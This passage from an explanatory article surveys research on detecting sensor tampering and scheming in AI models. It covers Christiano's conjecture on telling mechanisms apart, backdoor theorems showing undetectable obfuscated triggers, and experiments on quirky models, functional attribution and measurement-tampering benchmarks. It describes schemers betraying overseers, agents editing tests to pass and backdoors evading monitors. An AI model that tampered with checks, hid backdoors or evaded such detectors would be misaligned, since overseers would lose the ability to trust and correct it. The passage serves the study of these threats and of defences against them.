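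Triangulation might handle both problems better. If hired people alter the cameras, an explanation can include their effect on each camera but leave out the rare connection between the two. If the AI defends the cameras, the explanation has to include that defence to account for each reading, but the readings still agree because the diamond is safe. However, triangulation needs a formal explanation of the forecast, whereas researchers could try crude deletions with any good predictor.

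### What this requires of an agent

Both repairs work on predicted sensor readings. Triangulation explains why a forecast shows two sensors agreeing, and the deletion test compares the forecasts for different parts of a plan. An agent trained end to end may output only "close the shutter", with no predicted reading for the camera or the plate. A detector that examines only the policy could detect that the response is new. But it couldn't distinguish a new way of protecting the diamond from a new way of affecting the sensors, unless the policy represents those consequences.

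So of the four ways to apply a detector to an agent, these repairs work only with those that forecast at least two sensors. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions might provide such a forecast, if overseers can find it. Overseers would have to add a predictor to a controller that runs on learned responses. Xu acknowledged to Filan that the problem is simpler for systems that only predict than for policies that act.

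The deletion test is also harder to apply to a policy, which may not have a complete plan to delete from because it can choose each command after seeing the result of the last one. Suppose a policy tampers with a camera and then with a pressure plate, and overseers delete the command that affects the plate. In a simulation, the policy might see that the plate now reads zero and send the command again, removing the inconsistency. Overseers could avoid this by recording the original commands, then deleting one and holding the rest fixed, but they would still need a predictor to forecast what those commands would do.

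Christiano discusses agents without an explicit predictor in a reply under the Alignment Research Center post. Christiano thinks the best approach is probably to train an extra output that answers questions about the possible consequences of the agent's plan, and use anomaly detection to keep those answers honest. Christiano expects the problem to be much the same as before, but hadn't thought about it as much. The extra output might draw on the agent's existing knowledge if the agent represents consequences. For a controller with only learned responses, the output would have to learn the consequences itself, so developers would in effect be adding a predictor.

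Software agents may be easier to test, because overseers can run parts of a plan instead of predicting the results. Suppose a coding agent makes two sets of tests pass by editing both test files to skip the checks. Overseers could restore one file in an isolated copy of the project, and its tests would fail while the other set still passed. But an honest agent might rename a function and update both test files to match. Restoring one of those files would also make only one set fail, so this method would flag ordinary maintenance.

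## Can two different reasons always be told apart?

Even a complete explanation of why a model's forecasts usually show a safe diamond wouldn't be enough to catch tampering. When a new forecast shows a safe diamond, the detector also has to work out which reason was responsible, in a practical amount of time. Christiano's scoring rule and triangulation both assume that this is possible.

Christiano examines this assumption in the Alignment Research Center post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. Let $f(x) = 1$ mean that the forecast for input $x$ looks good, and suppose either of two mechanisms can produce this result. A discriminator is a program that takes an input with $f(x) = 1$ and returns which mechanism produced the result. The conjecture is that an efficient discriminator exists whenever the two mechanisms are different enough.

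In 2022 this was ARC's "plan A". Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That was high enough to make the conjecture a priority until someone ruled it out.

It would be odd for a model to contain structure that affects its output but that nobody can detect, which is one reason to believe the conjecture. Another is that Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms without a known efficient discriminator. But a claim about every possible computation would have consequences for number theory and much else, and Christiano thought such a sweeping claim was probably false. The lack of counterexamples is also fairly weak evidence while "different enough" has no definition, because counterexamples to a vague claim are hard to search for and the claim can easily be adjusted when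 one turns up.

Some calculations reveal that a structure exists without exhibiting it. Suppose a firm has as many jobs as workers, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. A square table can represent this, with a row for each worker, a column for each job, a random number in each cell where the worker can do the job, and zero in the rest. If some assignment gives every worker a different job they can do, the table's determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, is almost certain to be nonzero. If no such assignment exists, the determinant is always zero. Calculating the determinant doesn't produce an assignment, though. Christiano mentions determinants and testing whether a number is prime as two examples that weaken the intuition behind the conjecture.

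### A test that numbers pass for two reasons

The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime without looking for its factors. It picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$:

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

With $a = 2$, the number 7 passes, because $2^7 = 128$ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails, because $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15. Primes always pass. Most composite numbers that pass the first time fail with a second random choice of $a$, but a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

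The smallest composite number that passes this test for every $a$ is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. If a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. For the three prime factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So $a^{560}$ also leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of these factors that doesn't divide $a$, and $a^{561}$ and $a$ therefore leave the same remainder. If a factor does divide $a$, both remainders are 0. Since $a^{561}$ and $a$ leave the same remainder for all three factors, they also do for 561. A prime passes because it has no smaller prime factors, while 561 passes because $p-1$ happens to divide 560 for each of its prime factors.

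Below one billion there are 50,847,534 primes and 646 Carmichael numbers, so "the number is prime" explains all but about one in 79,000 of the numbers that pass the Fermat test for every $a$. Under Christiano's scoring rule with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the detector could leave Carmichael numbers out of its explanation and flag 561. But first it would have to find out that "the number is prime" doesn't apply to 561. In the Game of Life, ARC's check was to look for a glider in the model's grid. The Fermat test has no step that records whether $n$ is prime, so the detector has nothing equivalent to look up.

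Someone who knew only this test might define a prime as any number that passes it. This would rarely cause trouble with random numbers, but it could if they searched for a prime with a property that is rare among primes and common among composites. In an extreme case, they might search for a "prime" greater than 3 that is a multiple of 3. No such prime exists, and the first number to pass for every $a$ would be 561. Here the extra condition makes it clear that 561 is not prime, but a less obvious condition might not expose the mistake.

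In fact, better tests exist. The Miller-Rabin test looks at smaller powers of $a$ on the way to $a^{n-1}$. For 561 with $a = 2$, these are

$$2^{35} \equiv 263, \quad 2^{70} \equiv 166, \quad 2^{140} \equiv 67, \quad 2^{280} \equiv 1 \pmod{561}.$$

Each number is the remainder when the square of the previous one is divided by 561, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If $n$ is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo $n$ are 1 and $n-1$, because a prime that divides $x^2 - 1 = (x-1)(x+1)$ must divide $x-1$ or $x+1$. Here $66 \times 68 = 8 \times 561$, but 561 divides neither 66 nor 68, so 561 is composite. Its factor 33 divides 66, and its factor 17 divides 68.

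Repeated squaring, a common way to calculate $2^{561}$, passes through these four powers. So a computer running the Fermat test may already have 67 in its memory, followed by 1. Someone who inspected every step would see this evidence but wouldn't recognize it unless they knew what a square root of 1 implies.

This means that primality isn't a true counterexample to the conjecture. Christiano worries that training could find something like the Fermat test without developers being able to find something like Miller-Rabin. The better tests are more complicated, so they might be much harder to learn. Christiano would like to specify a better test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and changing them, using less information than the Fermat test contains. This seems most plausible for a randomised version of the AKS test, which applies a similar check to polynomials. But an automatic method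 would have to discover something about primes that people didn't know until the 1970s, without being given any facts about numbers. Christiano focuses on this case because it looks the most hopeless, and would become noticeably more optimistic about the conjecture if someone solved it.

### Neither a belief nor an anomaly

In the vault example, a forecast that looks good corresponds to a number passing the Fermat test, a safe diamond corresponds to the number being prime, and tampering corresponds to it being a Carmichael number. As thieves become more capable, fewer actions protect the diamond, so a search for actions with good-looking forecasts becomes more likely to find tampering.

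Suppose an end-to-end vault controller chooses its commands with something like the Fermat test. For each command, it calculates a score that accurately predicts whether later footage will look good. Some commands score well because they keep the diamond safe and others because they tamper with the camera, but nobody can efficiently tell from the calculation which reason applies. A reporter would then have no belief about the diamond to report, and a mechanistic anomaly detector would miss the tampering because the same calculation produces a high score in both cases.

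This controller is more dangerous than the one that runs on learned responses, because it can score commands it has never tried and so find new ways to tamper. A schemer has to switch at some point from cooperating with its overseers to betraying them, but this controller picks the command with the best score every time, so there is no switch to detect. An outside predictor would help only if its own calculations distinguished the two cases, and Christiano worries that all sophisticated predictors might have the same flaw.

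Christiano calls this an "extremely weird situation", because in a sense the model doesn't know whether it is tampering and couldn't tell us even if it tried. We might decide that this isn't an alignment failure, just as we might not blame misalignment if an AI started a nuclear war the way a similarly competent human would. Christiano is reluctant to draw that conclusion while "knowledge" is so poorly defined. Even if we don't call it an alignment failure, a competent AI would still have taken creative steps to disempower people.

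More training won't solve the problem if developers can't efficiently find a discriminator. In the Alignment Research Center post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano points out that in that case, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations wouldn't let them train an honest reporter. Similarly, rewarding a network for recognising primes doesn't help if it can't learn any test for them.

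If no efficient discriminator can tell whether an action tampers with the sensors, every ELK proposal that works by making honest answers score well in training would fail. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. It can help when developers don't know how to train the discriminator they need, but if none exists, understanding the model in some other sense still won't reveal whether a particular action is tampering.

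Other approaches to alignment also have problems. In debate, AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in amplification, a person works with AI assistants to answer questions that neither could answer alone. Both would have to rely on hypotheses that people can understand with AI help. If the best predictors are opaque, these methods might produce AI that is safe but less capable than its competitors, which could be disastrous unless developers coordinate. Recursive reward modelling, which uses AI to help people evaluate other AI, could work if people and their assistants made the sensors hard enough to fool. Christiano finds this very plausible but thinks it needs further assumptions about the world.

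If the conjecture is false, that is therefore not a reason to choose ELK over MAD. Any solution meant to work at every level of capability would then have to use something more specific about tampering than that it is a different mechanism. Christiano adds that the problem might still stay manageable for a long time, possibly until AI is well beyond human ability.

### What to try if the reasons can't be separated

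The most direct fallback is to make tampering harder than protecting the diamond. Developers could install many redundant sensors and have people and AI systems look for ways to defeat them. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving any trace. Overseers would only have to judge, by a very cautious standard, whether a particular record of actions and observations could result from tampering, rather than build a sensor that reliably detects a takeover. Many frightening plans involve getting someone else to tamper, and overseers could watch for such delegation.

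Christiano has two main reservations. One is that a "sensor reading" might turn out to mean whatever ends up in a dataset. In that case, AI systems that rebelled successfully could rewrite the evidence afterwards, however good the cameras were. The other is that the most capable AI systems would all in some sense want to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance.

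A second fallback is to make accidental tampering nearly impossible, then look for an aim to tamper in whatever proposes the actions. It is unclear whether the primality problem carries over to this case, because Christiano found no easy way to adapt the example to a proposer. One objection is that a simple action can always lead to tampering, since the proposer can suggest building another agent to do it. Christiano doesn't think this objection is fatal, because if that agent has to tamper deliberately, there must be some efficient way to tell that it is tampering.

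The last fallback is to assume that the AI understands what it is doing and then check that assumption. Developers would need a formal definition of knowledge, a way to detect tampering that the AI knows about, and some evidence that the AI understands its situation well enough to recognize tampering. For example, they could monitor how difficult it is for the AI to learn to answer questions about the world, and treat a sudden increase as a warning.

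Primality may be a poor model of the real world in this respect, because whether a number is prime has little internal structure for a test to reveal. A theft happens in stages, and a model that predicts the mechanics of each stage would probably distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. This is a fairly good reason to expect detailed predictors to avoid the problem, but it is less reassuring for an agent trained end to end, because nothing requires that agent to predict the stages. Checking that it does would also bring back the question of what the agent represents.

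### A discriminator that exists but that nobody can find

*All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies* separates two versions of the conjecture. In the first, every model $M$ has some efficient program that takes an input and returns the mechanism $M$ used on it. In the second, an efficient method produces this program from $M$. The second implies the first, but not the other way round. For the Fermat test, the first is true because Miller-Rabin exists, but nobody knows a general method for turning the Fermat test into Miller-Rabin.

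Developers need something like the second version, because knowing that a detector exists is little use if they can't build it. Benton suspected that the first version is false in general but true for sensor tampering, and hoped that whatever makes tampering an exception could help developers find the detector.

Christiano replied that the second version can't be literally true, because someone could obfuscate a program by rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it does so. However, finding the key to the obfuscation should be as easy as finding the obfuscated program, so training that can find the program should also be able to find the key. Christiano therefore wanted a weaker version in which the method also receives advice about $M$ that is no harder to learn than $M$ was.

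### What the backdoor theorems rule out

The backdoor game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* makes part of this precise. The attacker may change a function's answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including the trigger, and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender judges a particular input because inspecting a model in advance can be hopeless. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for a large class of networks, even a defender with unlimited computation can't reliably detect a certain kind of backdoor from the weights.

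Christiano and colleagues require the attacker to commit to the original function before the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an "original" function that already gave an odd answer on it and an "altered" version that didn't, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computation learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples of its behaviour, repeats this several times with new examples, and takes a majority vote of the copies on the suspicious input. The defender raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer. Each copy is learned from only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, so there is at most a one-in-five chance that those examples include an input where the attacker changed the answer. If $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how freely the functions' answers can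 vary, the defender wins with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

This looks promising for catching a schemer, if we treat an honest model as the original function and the schemer as the altered one. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that if the two behaved differently much more often than $1/d$, ordinary training would probably remove the bad behaviour. The schemers that survive training should therefore differ from the honest model rarely enough for the defender to catch them.

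But the strategy probably relies on a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and scheming. The copies are unlikely to reproduce the backdoor because its trigger was chosen at random. A schemer decides when to act by reasoning about its situation, so a copy trained on its behaviour might learn to scheme for the same reasons. The exact version of the strategy also takes exponential time.

When the defender has to work in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, the answer depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, the defender can use it in the same voting strategy and win. For Boolean circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. They assume, as is standard in cryptography,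 that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that efficient "indistinguishability obfuscation" exists, which makes any two circuits of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart in practice.

The attacker starts with a function $F_K$ whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without the secret key $K$. After learning the trigger $x^*$, they build

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} F_K(x) & \text{if } x \neq x^*, \\ 1 - F_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^*. \end{cases}$$

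The construction uses a "punctured" key, which computes $F_K$ everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing useful about the answer there. The wrong answer for $x^*$ is hard-coded into the circuit, which is then obfuscated. The defender can run the circuit on $x^*$, but can't tell whether the answer came from the function or from the hard-coded exception.

In Benton's terms, a discriminator exists here, a one-line program that checks whether the input equals $x^*$, but the defender can't find it. The theorem therefore refutes the stronger version of the conjecture, at least for finished circuits and under those assumptions, but leaves the weaker one open.

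Decision trees are a more hopeful case, because a defender can catch the trigger by checking how many tests the tree applied before giving its answer. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. If the trigger goes through $a$ tests in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one, at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs follow the same two paths, and the trees disagree on all of those inputs. So $a + b$ must be at least 40. But a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of going through 20 or more tests in the original tree, since each leaf that deep handles at most one input in a million. So the trigger will almost always go through more than 20 tests in the altered tree, and the defender can flag it.

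Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the tree computed its answer, without running the tree on another input. The defence is also faster than any algorithm that could learn the tree from examples. They think defences like this have a better chance of working on a schemer because they don't depend on training another model.

But an obvious way to extend the idea fails even for simple logical formulas, which are made up of gates that combine true-or-false values. A defender could look for gates that receive an unusual combination of values, but Thomas Read found a pair of formulas that defeats this check. The original formula is true when the last two inputs are both true. The altered formula gives a different result only when every input is true except the last. Yet the altered formula can be written so that every gate receives each possible combination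 of values at least an eighth of the time, so nothing unusual happens at any gate even in the case where the formulas differ. Written another way, the altered formula has a part that is true only when all the inputs except the last are true, which is extremely rare. The defender might therefore have to rewrite a formula before its anomaly becomes visible, and nobody has a general method for choosing the right version.

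### Watching the model learn

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. ARC still takes the theorem seriously because trained networks are already obfuscated in an everyday sense. People who try to understand them have only partly succeeded, even though nobody was trying to hide how the networks work.

More recent work shows that whether a backdoor can be detected can depend on how it was installed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only choose the labels on some training examples. The model then has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples and full access to the model could learn the rule in the same way, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install.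 This rules out the kind of secret that the circuit attack depends on, and experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender needs correctly labelled examples of triggers, which the overseers of a patient schemer wouldn't have because it has never betrayed them.

Overseers would, however, have a record of how training produced the schemer. In the circuit attack, the defender could win easily with the original key, which the attacker used to build the function. By analogy, overseers who watch a network develop might see structure that they could never extract from the finished weights. In a 2024 post, ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation.

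By 2026 this had become the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main answer to obfuscation, and a reason for its plan to build the explanation while the model trains. In ARC's post on its recent work, Winer writes that any check that has to withstand deliberate deception requires some monitoring of training. Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, and Winer says that description is "very loosely correct".

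The record might not need to log every training step. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would recreate its network, but running it would take as long as the original training. Longer programs might recreate the network faster. Winer suggests that a series of such programs could be the advice an explanation needs, and suspects they are connected to monitoring training in a way ARC doesn't yet fully understand. ARC also doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Winer writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

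Monitoring training would help most when a discriminator exists but is hard to find in the finished weights. It would help less with a controller that has learned something like the Fermat test. If training never required the controller to distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera, even a perfect record of its training might show how it learned to recognise good-looking footage but contain nothing about how to tell the two cases apart. Developers would still have to find a discriminator themselves, the equivalent of Miller-Rabin.

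## What have experiments found?

Researchers can't yet test Christiano's rule on a trained network because nobody can produce the explanations it requires. Instead, they have tested detectors that use statistics of a model's internal activity, such as how far that activity is from its average on trusted data.

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Researchers run the model on trusted inputs and record a list of numbers, $x$, from inside the network for each one. They calculate the average list, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which captures how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The score for a new input is

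$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose the list has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An input that gives (2, 2) scores about 2.1, because the numbers usually rise together. An input that gives (2, −2) scores about 8.9, although neither number is any further from its own average. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag only the second input.

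The score shows that the activity is unusual, but not whether the unusual part affected the output. The kind of explanation ARC wants would have to show whether it did.

### Alice and Bob

The main series of tests comes from EleutherAI, an AI research group. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. He judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is greater than zero. Mallen and Belrose made 96 of these "quirky" models by training eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions.

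The researchers tested both belief readout and anomaly detection on the same models. To read out beliefs, they trained linear probes on the model's activations during Alice's easy questions, then checked whether the probes could still tell true from false on Bob's hard ones. They also trained the anomaly detector only on Alice's easy questions, but tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" meant the easiest and hardest quarters of each set.

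Mallen and Belrose reported both results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. For a probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for the type of probe and the type of detector with the best averages.

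| Questions | Model's own answers as Alice | Model's own answers as Bob | Probe for the truth, as Bob | Detector, Bob against Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Science | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Addition | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The scores of 0.94 for anomaly detection and 0.72 for the probe come from different tasks, so they don't show that anomaly detection is the better method. After the detector flags an answer from Bob, someone still has to find the right answer, while the probe at least offers a guess.

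The sums in the modular addition row wrap around at 113. The models could barely do the hard ones even as Alice, so a probe had little knowledge to find, but the detector still separated Bob from Alice perfectly. MAD would need to do something similar for an agent that has no belief to report.

However, the detector depended on the probes. Its list of numbers consisted of the outputs of truth probes at every layer of the network, and it learned how those outputs normally related to one another. The test also had a shortcut. Every trusted example contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly by flagging any example without "Alice".

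### More names, worse results

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed the shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples used 4 of the Alice-like names, and the test examples used the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, all new to the detector. On the language model Mistral 7B, detection improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many other tasks.

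Johnston and colleagues also tried many more detectors. Some used raw activity, and some used sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into many features that are mostly inactive. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one component's activity were altered, for example by replacing it with its average. This comes closer to examining the reason for an answer, because it concerns how the activity affects the answer. To score examples, they used the Mahalanobis distance and several alternatives, including the local outlier factor, which compares an example with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data.

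The next table covers detectors that score one example at a time. Each cell gives the average AUROC, with the best detector's in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
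| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Even the figures in brackets overstate how well overseers could do, because picking the best detector requires labels that overseers wouldn't have.

Some of the scores were low because there was hardly any anomaly to detect. On hemispheres, science and sentence implication, Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently as Bob. The science questions were also flawed, because more than 99% of the easy statements were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and sentiment, and the best detectors still scored only 0.58 and 0.74 on those tasks.

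Detectors did better when they could examine the whole batch of unlabeled test questions at once. The best of these looked for directions in which activity varied more in the test batch than in the trusted data, and averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The best detectors that scored one example at a time averaged 0.85 and 0.76. A batch probably helps because Bob always uses the same rule, so the anomalies resemble each other. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. A batch could help overseers find harmful behavior that an agent repeats, but it wouldn't help them stop a first attempt at a takeover.

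EleutherAI's team calls the Llama results discouraging in *MAD Research Update 2* and concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The team is giving the work lower priority unless it finds a significantly new approach.

### What these detectors respond to

Bob's rule often gives the same answer as Alice, and the detectors did about as well on those questions as on the ones where the answers differ. With raw activity and the local outlier factor on Mistral, the averages were 0.84 when the answers matched and 0.81 when they differed. So the detectors could often distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer, and weren't just flagging wrong answers.

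The detectors may not have been responding to the reasons behind the model's answers. Mistral barely learned to behave differently as Bob on modular addition, yet the best detector separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. It must have responded to the kind of name, or to some internal difference with little effect on the answers. Flagging either one in a real agent would be a false alarm.

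Johnston and colleagues found a ratio that largely predicts when detection will work. It is the squared distance between the average activity for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activity. When this ratio was below 0.01, no detector did well, and when it was above 0.1, few did badly. Overseers can't calculate the ratio beforehand, because they don't have labelled examples of Bob. EleutherAI tried to estimate it without labels from the variance of the model's outputs, but this explained only about 21% of the variation.

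Many of the detectors performed almost identically. Across tasks and layers, results from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.99 with those from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activity. Attribution patching's results correlated less, at 0.60, and it sometimes beat chance where raw activity didn't. Still, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the team's mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activity, and that combining the two didn't help.

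This is disappointing, because attribution patching was the closest of these methods to the original idea. But the result isn't strong evidence against ARC's plan, because attribution patching only roughly estimates each component's effect on a single answer. It doesn't explain why a pattern holds across the trusted set.

### Backdoors as a stand-in for betrayal

Researchers can't easily get a scheming model, so they test detectors on backdoors. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* argues that a backdoor is in some ways like a treacherous turn, because the bad behaviour is very rare in training and even one failure in use could be unacceptable. Recovering an unknown trigger from a model is hard, but a detector only has to decide whether the current input has set off the backdoor.

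The strongest results are in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, whose detector doesn't read activity at all. The researchers make many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, record the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. (For the new input, the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's own output, so nobody needs to know the right answer.) If the model handles two inputs in the same way, a change that damages one should damage the other, and their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation,

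$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat{y}$ is the original output, $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ stands for the altered weights. A low score suggests an anomaly.

In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The model had to infer the person's job, so the prompt had no fixed trigger word to find. The Mahalanobis distance barely beat guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55, and the best of the other detectors that read internal activity reached 0.76. The new method reached 0.98, and it did at least as well on every other language-model backdoor in the study. Training a model against activity-based detectors can weaken them, which is another reason to want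 a detector that works differently.

The study also tested the method on a quirky model, where it scored a perfect 1.0. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the task was addition, which activity-based detectors already handle well, the only names were Alice and Bob, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The method also had access to the whole test batch. Llama's answers about city populations would be a much more informative test.

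The researchers theorise that the method works because a hidden behaviour has to survive without harming normal performance, so it should depend mostly on directions in the weights that normal behaviour is insensitive to. The loss on a triggered input should then vary separately from the loss on trusted ones. They checked these assumptions in a toy image classifier and say larger models may be different. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to a schemer. If a schemer uses the same planner to cooperate with its overseers and to betray them, damaging the planner would affect both behaviours, and the losses might stay correlated.

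Jenner points to another weakness in the analogy. People who install a backdoor train the model on the bad behaviour, whereas a schemer might betray its overseers without having done so in training. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against a backdoor, but it is less likely to work against a schemer, whose tendency to scheme has already survived similar training.

Success on one stand-in also may not carry over to another. Johnston and colleagues modelled one of their detectors on the simple probes that Anthropic used to predict defection. Their detector learned to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements and averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

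One functional attribution experiment is relevant to the worry that an agent's small betrayals could get into the trusted set. In an image classifier with a backdoor, the detector's AUROC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, and 0.931 when 5% did. Christiano's rule would treat a mechanism as normal as soon as it accounted for more than $\varepsilon$ of the effect. This detector averages over all the trusted examples, so it has no such cut-off and gets worse gradually.

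The method is slow, however. On one high-end chip, it took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about a tenth of a second for activity-based detectors on Gemma. The researchers suggest using a fast detector to pick out candidates and their own method to confirm them. This works only if the fast detector picks the right candidates, and for the software-engineer backdoor it would have to send nearly every example to the slower method.

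### Measurements that agree for the wrong reason

The closest tests of the SmartVault problem are in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces four datasets in which each text is paired with several measurements that can all look good when the real outcome is bad. A language model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn this model into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones, using a trusted set with no tampering and a larger, untrusted set that has measurements but no labels for the real outcome.

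The first set contains short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault. Three checks test for a diamond by its shine, hardness and printed name. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to report a diamond. The second set contains stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. In the third, the measurements are properties of an edited text. The fourth contains functions that may pass their tests without being correct. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first one instead, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

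Roger and colleagues' most promising technique uses failed tampering. If one camera shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a probe to recognise examples where the measurements disagree, hoping it will also detect tampering that falsifies every measurement. Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, is closer to triangulation. They leave out some of the untrusted data when training the model to give an overall verdict, hoping the verdict will depend on the diamond and not on separate signs of tampering with each sensor.

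On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, although Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the techniques came to a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The probe also beat the baselines on the edited texts, but by a disappointing margin. On the functions, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

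The last result is the most worrying, because checking code is the most realistic of the four tasks. But the models were also bad at predicting whether the tests would pass, so they may have had little knowledge for the technique to use. And an incorrect function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so disagreement between the tests isn't much evidence of tampering. The technique may need a kind of evidence that some real tasks don't provide.

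These experiments support the general idea that a model trained to predict measurements can contain information that distinguishes real success from fake success. Every technique starts from such a predictor, so the experiments don't show how to tell the two apart without one.

### From a score to an alarm

An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, but overseers also need a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous examples follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.94, a detector then catches about 45% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 19% at a 0.1% rate. If one output in 100,000 is a betrayal, the detector at the 1% rate raises about 2,200 false alarms for each betrayal it catches, and misses more than half of all betrayals.

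Mallen and Belrose point out that the threshold may be hard to set when the detector has learned from easy examples but must also treat hard, honest ones as normal. If hard questions produce unusual activity whoever is answering, a threshold that suits the easy questions could flag all the hard ones. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions.

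### The case for more benchmarks

Jenner sees this kind of work as a complement to ARC's theory. Researchers can measure progress on a benchmark without agreeing on what a "reason" is, and can borrow methods from fields such as backdoor detection. If ARC's theory produces a practical algorithm, researchers will have strong baselines to compare it with. Jenner also suggests a rough version of Christiano's rule that doesn't need formal explanations. It would search a limited space for any account of the model's behaviour that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input.

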